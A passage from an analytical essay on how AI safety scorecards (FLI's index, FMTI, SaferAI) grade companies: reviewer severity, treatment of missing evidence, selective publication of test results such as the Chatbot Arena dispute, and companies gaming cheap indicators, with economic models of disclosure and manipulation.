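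If all seven graders scored every domain, replacing one of them with someone a full grade more lenient would raise every score by 1/7 of a point, or about 0.14. The companies would stay in the same order, but five of the nine overall letter grades would change. OpenAI would get a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI a D-. Anthropic would get a B-, so FLI could no longer report that no company scored above a C+.

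The order could change if the new reviewer were more lenient towards only one company. A shift of 0.14 is far larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and about as large as the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral. Scores were closer still in the winter edition, where the bottom five companies, from xAI to Alibaba Cloud, were between 0.02 and 0.08 apart. One of the eight reviewers could have moved a score by 0.125, enough to lift Meta from sixth place to fourth.

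Some reviewers had more influence than others, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assigned them only to domains in their field. The seven reviewers' shares of the overall score add up to 1, so the average share is 0.14 however FLI divided the work. But a reviewer who graded all six domains with two colleagues in each would have a share of one third, while one who graded a single domain with all six colleagues would have 1/42. In the winter edition, FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. With three reviewers, one who is a full grade more lenient raises the domain score by 0.33, and the overall score by 0.06 through that domain alone.

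Assigning reviewers by field can also make a domain look difficult when its reviewers are just strict. If the people who graded existential safety graded little else, nobody could tell from the grades whether the low results came from weak companies or strict reviewers. McManus and colleagues could put all their examiners on a common scale only because enough of them had worked with different partners. FLI's written grading scales help, but reviewers still have to interpret them.

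Correcting FLI's scores for reviewers' severity would be difficult because a reviewer who graded nine companies in six domains would produce only 54 grades. In the medical exam, an estimate of an examiner's severity after 50 candidates had a standard error of 0.19, more than half the standard deviation between examiners (0.33). For examiners with fewer than 40 candidates, the correlation between estimates from two separate periods was only 0.13.

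The correction might not change much either. Adjusting the marks would have changed the result for only 4% of the medical candidates, and McManus and colleagues thought pairing strict examiners with lenient ones might be more effective and easier to justify. For a scorecard, the simplest equivalent is to have the same people grade every company.

Keeping the same reviewers from one edition to the next also helps. If the two reviewers who left FLI's panel had been half a grade more lenient than the other six, their departure alone could have lowered every score by about 0.125, four times the drop that took OpenAI below a C+. FLI could check this by calculating how much the average grades from the six reviewers on both panels changed in the domains they graded both times. Publishing only that change would not reveal anyone's grades.

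### The case for discretion

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets its reviewers decide the weights and also tells them not to treat its summaries of relevant laws and codes as an official rubric. An advantage of this freedom is that an expert can notice when a company's risk thresholds are not binding in practice, as FLI's reviewers did with xAI. A checklist might give credit just for having thresholds.

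FLI acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts use their own weights and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. But because individual grades are confidential, readers cannot tell how large the problem is. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies in their own field, but FLI could also publish the number of reviewers and the standard deviation of their grades for each domain, without naming anyone.

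### Smaller decisions and published reasons

For example, two team members of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Initial scores averaged about 31 points out of 100, and two people who each answered yes at random 31% of the time would agree on 57% of the indicators. The graders' actual agreement rate is about three quarters of the way from 57% to 100%. This is a good result, but the 138 disagreements still amount to almost 11 per company, and the seven companies in the middle group are all within 20 points of each other.

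Two scorers can agree and still be wrong, since both can miss the same document. After companies saw their initial scores and replied, the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These replies help correct scores that are too low, but a company has little reason to point out a score that is too high.

FMTI's agreement rate can't be used to estimate how well FLI's reviewers agree, because deciding yes or no on one indicator is much easier than choosing a single grade for up to ten indicators.

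SaferAI's criteria require more judgment than FMTI's. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree, and that the boundary between a grade of 25% and one of 50% is not always sharp. Changing a grade from one to the other on a criterion of average weight changes a company's overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such changes could erase Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI.

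Each criterion had one initial scorer, so the same person's strictness applied to all twelve companies. But the two researchers who reviewed the scores may have stayed closer to those scores than they would have if scoring from scratch, and the process cannot produce an agreement rate like FMTI's.

Checking that scores are consistent between companies might miss a difference between the two initial scorers, one of whom handled only governance. If a stricter researcher had made every company's governance score 30% lower, Anthropic and OpenAI would be almost level overall. The check would not reveal the researcher's strictness, because every company's governance score would have fallen by the same proportion. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so an outsider could rescore the governance criteria to look for such a difference.

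### Medians and trimmed means

A scorecard can also limit the influence of unusual grades by using the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest grades and averages the rest. Suppose six reviewers give a company 1.0, 1.0, 1.3, 1.3, 1.7 and 1.7, and a seventh gives it an A- (3.7). The mean is 1.67, the trimmed mean 1.40 and the median 1.30.

This protection makes the result less precise when all the graders are sound. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the variance increases as follows:

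| Number of graders | Trimmed mean, compared with the mean | Median, compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% more variance | 47% more variance |
| 5 | 14% more variance | 43% more variance |
| 3 | 35% more variance | 35% more variance |

With three graders, trimming leaves only the middle grade, so the trimmed mean equals the median. With seven reviewers, the median is always one of the letter grades, so companies would often tie within a domain. Any company with four Fs for existential safety would score 0 in that domain, whatever grades the other three reviewers gave.

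Neither method distinguishes an eccentric grade from a well-informed one. FLI gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because some of them may not know recent Chinese law well. A reviewer who knows it well might have good reason to grade Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai differently from the others, and a trimmed mean would discard those grades.

For a domain with seven reviewers, a trimmed mean is still a reasonable choice, because it loses little precision and stops one extreme grade from deciding a close ranking. With only three reviewers, FLI would do better to keep the plain mean and recruit more.

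## How missing evidence is scored

For many indicators, a company has published nothing for graders to assess. It may never have run the relevant test, or it may have run it and kept a good or bad result private. The scorecard's designers still have to decide how to score the missing evidence.

### Four treatments of a blank

Suppose a company scores 70 out of 100 on one safety test and 30 on another, and publishes only the 70. Its true average is 50. A competitor publishes both of its results, 60 and 54, which average 57. The order of the two companies depends on how graders treat the missing result:

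| Treatment of the blank | Company that hides the 30 | Competitor | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 35 | 57 | Competitor |
| Leave it out | 70 | 57 | Company that hides |
| Estimate it (here as 50) | 60 | 57 | Company that hides |
| Show a range | 35 to 85 | 57 | Undecided |

Leaving the blank out rewards a company for hiding any result below the average of its other results. Filling in an estimate rewards it for hiding any result below the estimate. Counting blanks as zero never rewards hiding, because no result is lower than zero, but it treats a company that never took the second test as if it had failed completely. Reporting a range avoids guessing, but anyone who wants a ranking has to pick a point within it. Picking the bottom is the same as counting the blank as zero, and picking the middle is the same as filling in 50.

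An estimate can also get worse from one edition to the next. Suppose true results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every company publishes in the first edition. In later editions, graders fill each blank with the average of the previous edition's published results. The first average is 50, so companies below 50 stop publishing. That raises the published average to 75, so companies below 75 stop too, and the average rises to 87.5. This continues until almost nobody publishes.

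If graders instead filled in each missing result with the average of the hidden results, they would use 25 after the first companies withheld theirs. Companies with results between 25 and 50 would then score higher by publishing, which would lower the hidden average to 12.5. This would repeat until only the worst still withheld their results.

### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the logic of this second process using a seller whose boxes might contain anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller promises on the label that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by promising seven. They should expect an unlabelled box to be empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label,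 the seller does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about salesmen who withhold information.

The argument holds only if the seller knows the quality, buyers know that the seller knows it, statements are true, and checking and communicating them take almost no money or effort. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check. A company's statement that it tests its models rigorously is also hard to check.

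### When a company may have no evidence

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some companies can safely stay silent if others have nothing to report, because graders cannot tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988.

Suppose quality q ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each company has evidence of its quality with probability p. Companies with evidence publish it if q is at least some threshold t. Two groups stay silent:

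- companies without evidence, a share 1 − p of the total, with an average quality of 1/2
- companies that hide a result below t, a share pt of the total, with an average quality of t/2

The average quality of all silent companies is therefore:

average quality of silent companies = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A grader who understands this will give a silent company that average. A company exactly at the threshold gets the same score whether it publishes or not, so t must equal the average. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

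pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The threshold is 0.41 if half of companies have evidence and 0.24 if 90% do. As that share approaches 100%, the threshold falls to zero, which is Grossman's result.

The table compares this fair estimate with counting blanks as zero. The error is the distance between a company's score and its true quality, averaged across all companies.

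| Companies with evidence | They stay silent below | Share of silent companies that are hiding something | Average error with the fair estimate | Average error with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.172 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.008 | 0.005 |

Scoring missing evidence as zero is harsh on companies that have none, but it makes all the companies that do have evidence publish it. In this example, it becomes the more accurate rule once about 83% of companies have evidence.

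Scorecard makers can do better than both by announcing in advance a value somewhat below the fair estimate. A lower value leads more companies to publish, and at first this benefit outweighs the extra harshness towards those that can't. The value with the smallest average error is (1 − p) / (2 − p), which is 0.33 when half of companies have evidence and 0.09 when 90% do. These figures assume that companies know the rule and respond to it.

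Silence is also weaker evidence of poor quality when publishing would hurt a company, for example by helping competitors or inviting lawsuits. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every company has evidence, and publishing hurts a company as much as losing c points. If companies below a threshold t stay silent, their average quality is t/2. A company at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and silence when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent, including some companies that are clearly better than the worst.

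A scorecard can therefore draw stronger conclusions from silence if it asks for evidence that every company has or can produce cheaply. (The model leaves out a further problem, which is that companies can choose which tests to run.)

### Rules that never reward hiding

Computer scientists have tested similar rules on real data in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020). The paper begins with American college applicants, who can take either or both of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. A college cannot tell an applicant who took only one test from one who took both and hid a low score, so if it accepts the first, it has to accept the second.

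The researchers call a rule truthful if no one can improve their result by withholding a fact. To compare truthful rules with ordinary ones, they used records of credit applicants from four countries, balanced so that half of the applicants in each set deserved approval. They deleted 20% of the facts at random to represent information missing for innocent reasons. They then measured how often each rule made the right decision when applicants reported everything they had and when applicants hid whatever hurt them. The table gives the results with four facts per applicant.

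| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill blanks with typical values | 79.6% → 79.1% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% |
| Leave blanks out | 80.8% → 54.5% | 63.1% → 50.8% | 67.0% → 51.1% | 66.5% → 59.0% |
| Truthful rule | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |

Ignoring missing values worked well when applicants were honest but much worse when they were strategic. In Germany and Poland it was barely better than chance. Filling in missing values with estimates did better, and in Australia and Poland it matched the truthful rule. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the values they filled in there happened to be unfavourable, so applicants had little reason to hide anything. But when they used all the available facts, the accuracy of this method fell to about 50% in Poland and Taiwan.

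The truthful rule in the table combines several tests, each requiring certain facts, and gives applicants their best result from the tests they can complete. A simpler version adds up points, with no negative points and none for a blank. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) works this way because it counts "yes" answers. So does SaferAI's scale, which gives a framework 0% for any criterion the framework never mentions.

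Evidence that lowers a score is harder to handle, because a company gains by concealing it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues suggest inverting such measures. A scorecard could award ten points minus the number of safety incidents, instead of deducting a point for each one. A company that reported three incidents would get 7, and one that published no incident report would get 0. The scorecard would still need outside sources to catch companies that reported too few.

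Truthful rules can be unfair to people who lack evidence. In the college example, the most accurate truthful rule rejects applicants who took only the second test and did well on it, because accepting them would also let in everyone who did well on the second test and hid a bad result on the first. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare these applicants to immigrants who cannot get a credit card because they have no credit history, and consider this unfairness inevitable to some extent. A young AI company with few published documents is in a similar position.

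### Companies that did not answer FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no fixed rule for scoring missing evidence and lets its reviewers decide. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of evidence on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but all three companies got an F. If FLI had treated Mistral's governance as unknown and reported a range, Mistral's overall score would have been between 0.33 and about 1.05, assuming that its F stands for 0. With the other scores unchanged, Mistral could have ranked anywhere from last to fifth.

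FLI's survey is a better case for studying non-response, because companies could have answered most of it from their own files. Sixteen of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, and others are about outside testing and how companies use models internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The five companies that answered the survey hold the first five places. This doesn't show that answering raised their scores, since companies that do more for safety may also be more willing to describe it. But answers can fill gaps in what companies have published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, while the Future of Life Institute credits Meta and Google DeepMind with sharing details through the survey or publishing related material.

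Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, full credit for answering would add at most 0.07 points to a company's overall score (4.3 / 60). That is too little to affect most of the ranking, but it is seven times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, so this indicator alone could have decided which of them came fifth.

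xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began, and in the same edition it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its score dropped from 1.17 to 0.65, and losing credit for the survey indicator would explain at most 0.07 of that under equal weights. Missing answers could also have hurt its grades in other domains. However, the panel of reviewers had changed, and reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. The published grades do not allow anyone to separate these influences.

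FLI avoids blanks on some subjects by leaving out the indicator for every company. For example, it does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Leaving it out treats companies equally, but it removes an important part of safety from the ranking, and companies could keep a weakness out of the index if they all stayed quiet about it.

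Missing evidence can also mean different things in different countries. The Future of Life Institute tells its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. In terms of Dye's model, the probability that a company has a particular document depends on where it is based. Using the same estimate of that probability for every company that hasn't disclosed the document would therefore be too harsh on some and too generous to others.

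### Companies that wrote their own reports

FMTI asks companies to report on themselves. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers for the 2025 edition, and seven (30%) agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024 according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers wrote reports for six others that they considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

The remaining ten companies have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Having no score is the most generous treatment for a company that expects a low one, because it is left out of the ranking, while xAI, which also submitted no report, shares last place.

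The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points, and the other six average 25. Part of the gap exists because companies can report information that no outsider could find, such as how they organise their teams. Wan and colleagues found that for 59% of the indicators on the resources behind a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

But the seven companies that wrote their own reports had also chosen to take part, and may be more open in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as open model weights or terms of use, where writing a report could not help much. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5, a lead of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but a good part of the 29-point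 gap probably reflects which companies volunteered. Anthropic did not write its own report but still scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote theirs.

All 13 companies then had a week to give a first response to their initial scores. They clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each. If Google had not replied and had missed the average gain of 9.7 points, it would have fallen from fifth place to eighth. FMTI therefore partly measures how much work a company puts into responding to it, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

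The 2025 edition also distinguishes some companies that cannot provide information from those that refuse to. A company that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, gets the point if it admits this and names the party that has the information. A company barred by contract from disclosing something usually gets the point too if it explains the restriction.

A company earns no points for simply refusing to disclose information. Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic says the information is proprietary for 27. Distinguishing refusals from a lack of evidence is sensible because a company that has no evidence can say so and avoid getting the same score as companies that are hiding something. This depends on companies being truthful about what they don't have.

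### Whether such scores measure safety or paperwork

Critics object that if blanks count as zero, a scorecard tests documentation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, raised this objection to the first edition of FMTI in 2023. The critique's writers had an interest in how the index scored models, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models in it, or belonged to institutions that had.

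They called the index "a mostly pay-to-win game" in which a company could raise its score by hiring people to write a document for each indicator, without changing anything else. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48%, including half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model. Yet they thought OpenAI had revealed nothing significant about how it made GPT-4. They also denied that writing about possible harms counts as transparency, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries.

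BLOOM-Z lost points on FMTI for not disclosing policies on users' data, although it was a research model that anyone could download and its makers ran no commercial service around it. FMTI's researchers said they would award the points if a developer stated that it did not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about. Similarly, a developer that had received no government inquiries got a zero on that item unless it said so.

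EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOM-Z. Leaving such questions out of the score is right, provided that graders, not the company, decide what applies. A model with 50 points and ten inapplicable questions would score 50 out of 90, or 56%.

Only nine of the 100 indicators in FMTI's 2025 edition are unchanged, and several of the others are stricter. A company used to get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, even "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company can also get credit for admitting that a cloud provider holds the energy figures, which addresses another of EleutherAI's complaints.

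The 2025 results also suggest that a company doesn't need to be rich to rank high. Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, came second and third with 72 and 66 points, while Google, Amazon and Meta scored between 31 and 41. The effort a company puts into its written answers still matters. IBM came first with 95, and almost all of its answers copied the format of the researchers' examples.

The objection is more serious for SaferAI than for FMTI, because readers could easily read SaferAI's ratings as judgments of how well companies manage risk. Stelling and colleagues admit that they may underrate strong but undocumented practices. They reply that their criteria cover practices that companies should make public, and that a low score means the company's framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

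Zero is a fair score for a commitment that a company hasn't published, because outsiders can't hold the company to it. Zero is harder to justify for facts about how a company is run. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, but some of the others may have such people and not mention them in their frameworks. Zero is therefore an estimate for these criteria, and SaferAI could label it "not documented" so that readers don't take it as proof that a company lacks these people.

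### Details that should stay secret

Penalising missing answers is harder to justify for questions about security, because a full account of how a company protects its model could help someone steal it. A careful company may therefore have good reason to leave such a question blank, and a scorecard that gave more points for more detail would reward riskier disclosures.

FMTI tries to avoid this by requiring relatively little disclosure. It gives one point to companies that disclose the measures they use to prevent theft or unauthorised release of a model, and eight of the 13 earned it. Wan and colleagues think companies can publish this much with little or no loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google both did so, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. An earlier study of the White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published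 nothing on this subject by the end of 2024.

Google's reasons for withholding other information are harder to assess. It argues that exact figures for the computing power used in training, combined with other details, would reveal trade secrets and might help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Because withholding the figures also protects Google's commercial interests, graders cannot tell how much of the decision is about security. IBM and Writer do publish their computing figures, but their models may be less attractive targets.

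A list of security measures shows that a company has thought about theft, but not whether the measures would stop a capable attacker. Companies can safely provide such a list, so scorers could give credit for it and count a missing list as zero. For the details, scorers could accept a signed statement from an independent auditor with private access, and show a range of possible scores for companies without one.

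## Selective testing and cheap points

A company can answer every question on a scorecard and still give graders a distorted picture, because it decides which tests to run and which results to publish. It can run many tests and publish only the best result. It can also focus on the indicators that are easiest to improve. Both practices can raise its score without making its models safer.

### The best of many results

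Test results contain some luck, for example in which prompts the testers happened to pick. Suppose a model deserves 50 points on a safety test, and each result is normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the company runs n independent tests and publishes only the highest result, readers will on average see:

expected best result = 50 + 10 × eₙ

Here eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ:

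eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

This is about 0.85 for three tests, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so the first few extra tests bring most of the gain.

Three common ways of scoring evidence reward selective testing. A grader might take a company's best result, average whatever results it publishes (three, in the table below), or give credit if any result is above a threshold (here, 60).

| Tests run | Best result | Average of the best three | Chance of at least one result above 60 |
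|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 16% |
| 3 | 58.5 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 82% |
| 20 | 68.7 | 64.7 | 97% |

If this company ran three tests and published only the best, it would on average rank above a competitor that deserves 55 points and publishes its only test. The expected average of all the company's tests would stay at 50 however many it ran, and more tests would make that average more precise.

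A grader who knows how many tests a company ran can subtract the expected gain from picking the best result. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the highest results from a larger set can be more or less informative than the same number of random results, depending on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal, selection helps a grader who expects it. In the example above, the best of ten results has a standard deviation of only 5.9 points, compared with 10 for a single random result, so subtracting 15.4 points from it gives a better estimate. The average of all ten would be better still, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the errors are exponential, with a long upper tail, selection hurts. The best of ten then has a standard deviation of 12.4 points, because it often contains an unusually large error.

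In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues add that uncertainty about the number of tests tends to hurt the evaluator. A grader who sees 65 points and cannot tell whether they come from one test or from the best of ten does not know whether to estimate 65 or 50. Graders of AI companies are usually in this position. People may also be bad at adjusting for selective testing. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists, participants playing researchers selected evidence as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from its predictions.

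### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models on general quality, not safety. Users see two anonymous answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, accounting for the strength of its opponents.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and academic labs tested none.

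To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

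LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena also maintains that any developer may test several versions, and that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation confuses picking a lucky version with picking a better one, and that helping developers pick a better one is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

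The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's initial reply on social media, which stressed that the site only publishes the score of the model a company releases. He thought this missed the main point, that companies could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

LMArena has the better argument about the size of the lucky gain. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points each. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. However, LMArena's main defence would not work for most safety tests. A company typically runs a safety test before releasing a model and publishes the result once, so there are no new votes to correct for luck.

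Picking a version that truly does better on a test is also harmless only if the test measures what readers care about. The version with the most refusals on one safety benchmark might not be the one that behaves best in long conversations.

### What companies leave out

It is harder to find out how often companies publish safety results selectively, because outsiders see only the published ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, names selective testing or disclosure as a problem in companies' reports. It also criticises reports that claim a model beats the human average without saying which humans.

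Other studies show which subjects are missing from developers' reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reports scored close to zero on environmental costs, privacy and labour. The paper attributes some gaps to the difficulty of the tests and others to companies' priorities. One interviewee from a for-profit company described a reluctance to highlight risks. These findings don't prove that companies hid bad results.

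Revisions to safety frameworks are better evidence, because the earlier text is still available. Anthropic's policy used to require a new comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined partly as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods). *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that a later version replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. A regular schedule might be just as good, but the announcement gave the new schedule without mentioning that the old trigger was gone, so readers could not easily see the change.

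xAI's case is more troubling. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Dropping the thresholds cost xAI far less than meeting them would have.

Even a full set of results may describe a different model from the one people use. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish quantitative safety results and six compare versions, but that no public mechanism ties the results to the deployed model. Google's cloud service, for example, lets customers use a model name that always points to the latest stable version, so the model behind the name can change.

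### How much weight a cheap indicator deserves

A company can also raise its score by working on whatever earns points most easily. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test results, the teachers have a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on skills the tests don't measure. In general, people move their time towards the task with the higher return until the returns are equal or the other task gets no time. So when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the part that is easy to measure.

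*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies how to weight several indicators when those being scored can inflate them. Examples of such inflation include hospitals admitting healthy patients to improve their scorecards and law schools hiring their own graduates to rise in the rankings.

A simple case with two indicators follows from Ball's equations. Each indicator equals a company's true safety plus an independent error, and safety and both errors have a variance of 1. Nobody can inflate the first indicator, which might be the result of an outside test. The second might be the amount of detail in a company's policies. Inflating it by d costs the company d²/(2δ), where δ is its gaming ability, and adds b₂d to its score, where b₂ is the weight of the second indicator. The company therefore stops at d = b₂δ. If b₁ is the weight of the first indicator and δ has a standard deviation of 2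 across companies, the score's mean squared error is:

error = (1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁² + b₂² + 4b₂⁴

The last term is the damage from gaming. It grows with the fourth power of b₂ because a higher weight makes companies inflate more and also makes the inflation count for more. (The formula assumes that graders subtract the average inflation, so only differences between companies matter.)

| Weights (b₁, b₂) | Error if companies are honest | Error if companies game |
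|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3, best for honest companies | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 3/8 and 1/4, best for companies that game | 0.344 | 0.359 |
| 1/2 and 0, second indicator dropped | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Gaming reduces the best weight for the second indicator from a third to a quarter and changes the relative weights of the two indicators from 50:50 to 60:40. Dropping the second indicator would be a mistake because that would lose more information than the gaming destroys.

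Changing the weights of two indicators from equal to 60:40 can reverse a ranking. Suppose Company A scores 60 on the first indicator and 40 on the second, while Company B scores 45 and 58. B leads by 51.5 to 50 with equal weights, but A leads by 52 to 50.2 with the 60:40 split.

Ball shows that the damage comes from differences in how well companies can game the scores. If every company inflated its results by the same amount, graders could subtract that amount and lose no information. AI companies probably differ a lot in this ability, because some have large policy teams and others have almost nobody to write such documents.

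Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why it is hard to stick to a lower weight. In their example with one indicator, the right weight is 1 if nobody games. If people do game, a weight of 1 is no more accurate than ignoring the indicator. A grader who kept re-estimating the weight from the latest data would settle at 0.68, but the most accurate weight is 0.59. People game less at 0.59, so the data then seem to justify a weight of 0.74. If the grader raises the weight, people game more again. Scorecard makers therefore need to commit to their weights in advance.

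Grade boundaries create another incentive to look for easy points. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) presents a model in which people close to a pass mark choose easy manipulation, even though it might fail, over improvement that is certain to work but takes more effort. OpenAI was just below a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and needed only 0.12 more grade points in any one domain to reach it. A company in that position has a strong reason to look for an easy gain, though there is no evidence that OpenAI has tried to game the index.

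### When a cheap point is a real gain

Ball's model and Frankel and Kartik's model both assume that artificially raising an indicator improves nothing else. On a safety scorecard, though, some changes that take little effort are worth making for their own sake. In the summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute listed quite different kinds of changes that companies could make to improve their scores with "relatively modest effort".

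FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done after media reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Publishing an existing policy takes little work, but it lets employees and journalists compare the policy with what the company does. By the 2026 edition, only Anthropic of the four had done so. The others may have been unwilling to invite that scrutiny, in which case the indicator is more informative than the small effort required would suggest.

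Some of FLI's other suggestions would bring real gains but need much more than modest effort. It told OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity, Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research, and DeepSeek to fix its extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). FLI also asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the very advanced AI it hopes to build. A company could write such a plan in a week and never act on it, although critics could at least point out its flaws.

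One way to judge an easy point is to imagine a careless company earning it. If DeepSeek fixes its jailbreak problem, its models become harder to misuse, whatever its motives. If a careless company publishes its whistleblowing policy, it becomes easier to catch when it breaks that policy. But signing a vague pledge raises the company's score without making it any less dangerous or easier to catch.

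If an easy change is valuable in itself, giving its indicator a high weight is a simple way to encourage it. Once every company has made the change, the scorecard's makers can replace the indicator with a harder one.

### SaferAI's narrower scope

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted all public documents, including research papers and model cards. It later counted only safety frameworks, to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot or giving credit for one-off work. Stelling and colleagues add that model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company. Their example of work that may have been one-off is open-ended red-teaming (searching for a model's flaws without a fixed list), which Anthropic described in 2022. If Anthropic's current framework leaves this out, graders cannot tell whether the company still does it.

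Counting every document also works like taking the best result from many tests. Suppose each document has a 5% chance of describing a particular good practice. A company with ten documents has about a 40% chance of getting credit for it, and a company with 60 has about a 95% chance, even if neither is trying to game the ratings.

But the narrower scope makes promises the easiest way to earn points. Under SaferAI's criteria, a framework earns points for describing a process, whether or not the process is good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything, or for promising an audit and then choosing weak auditors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation.

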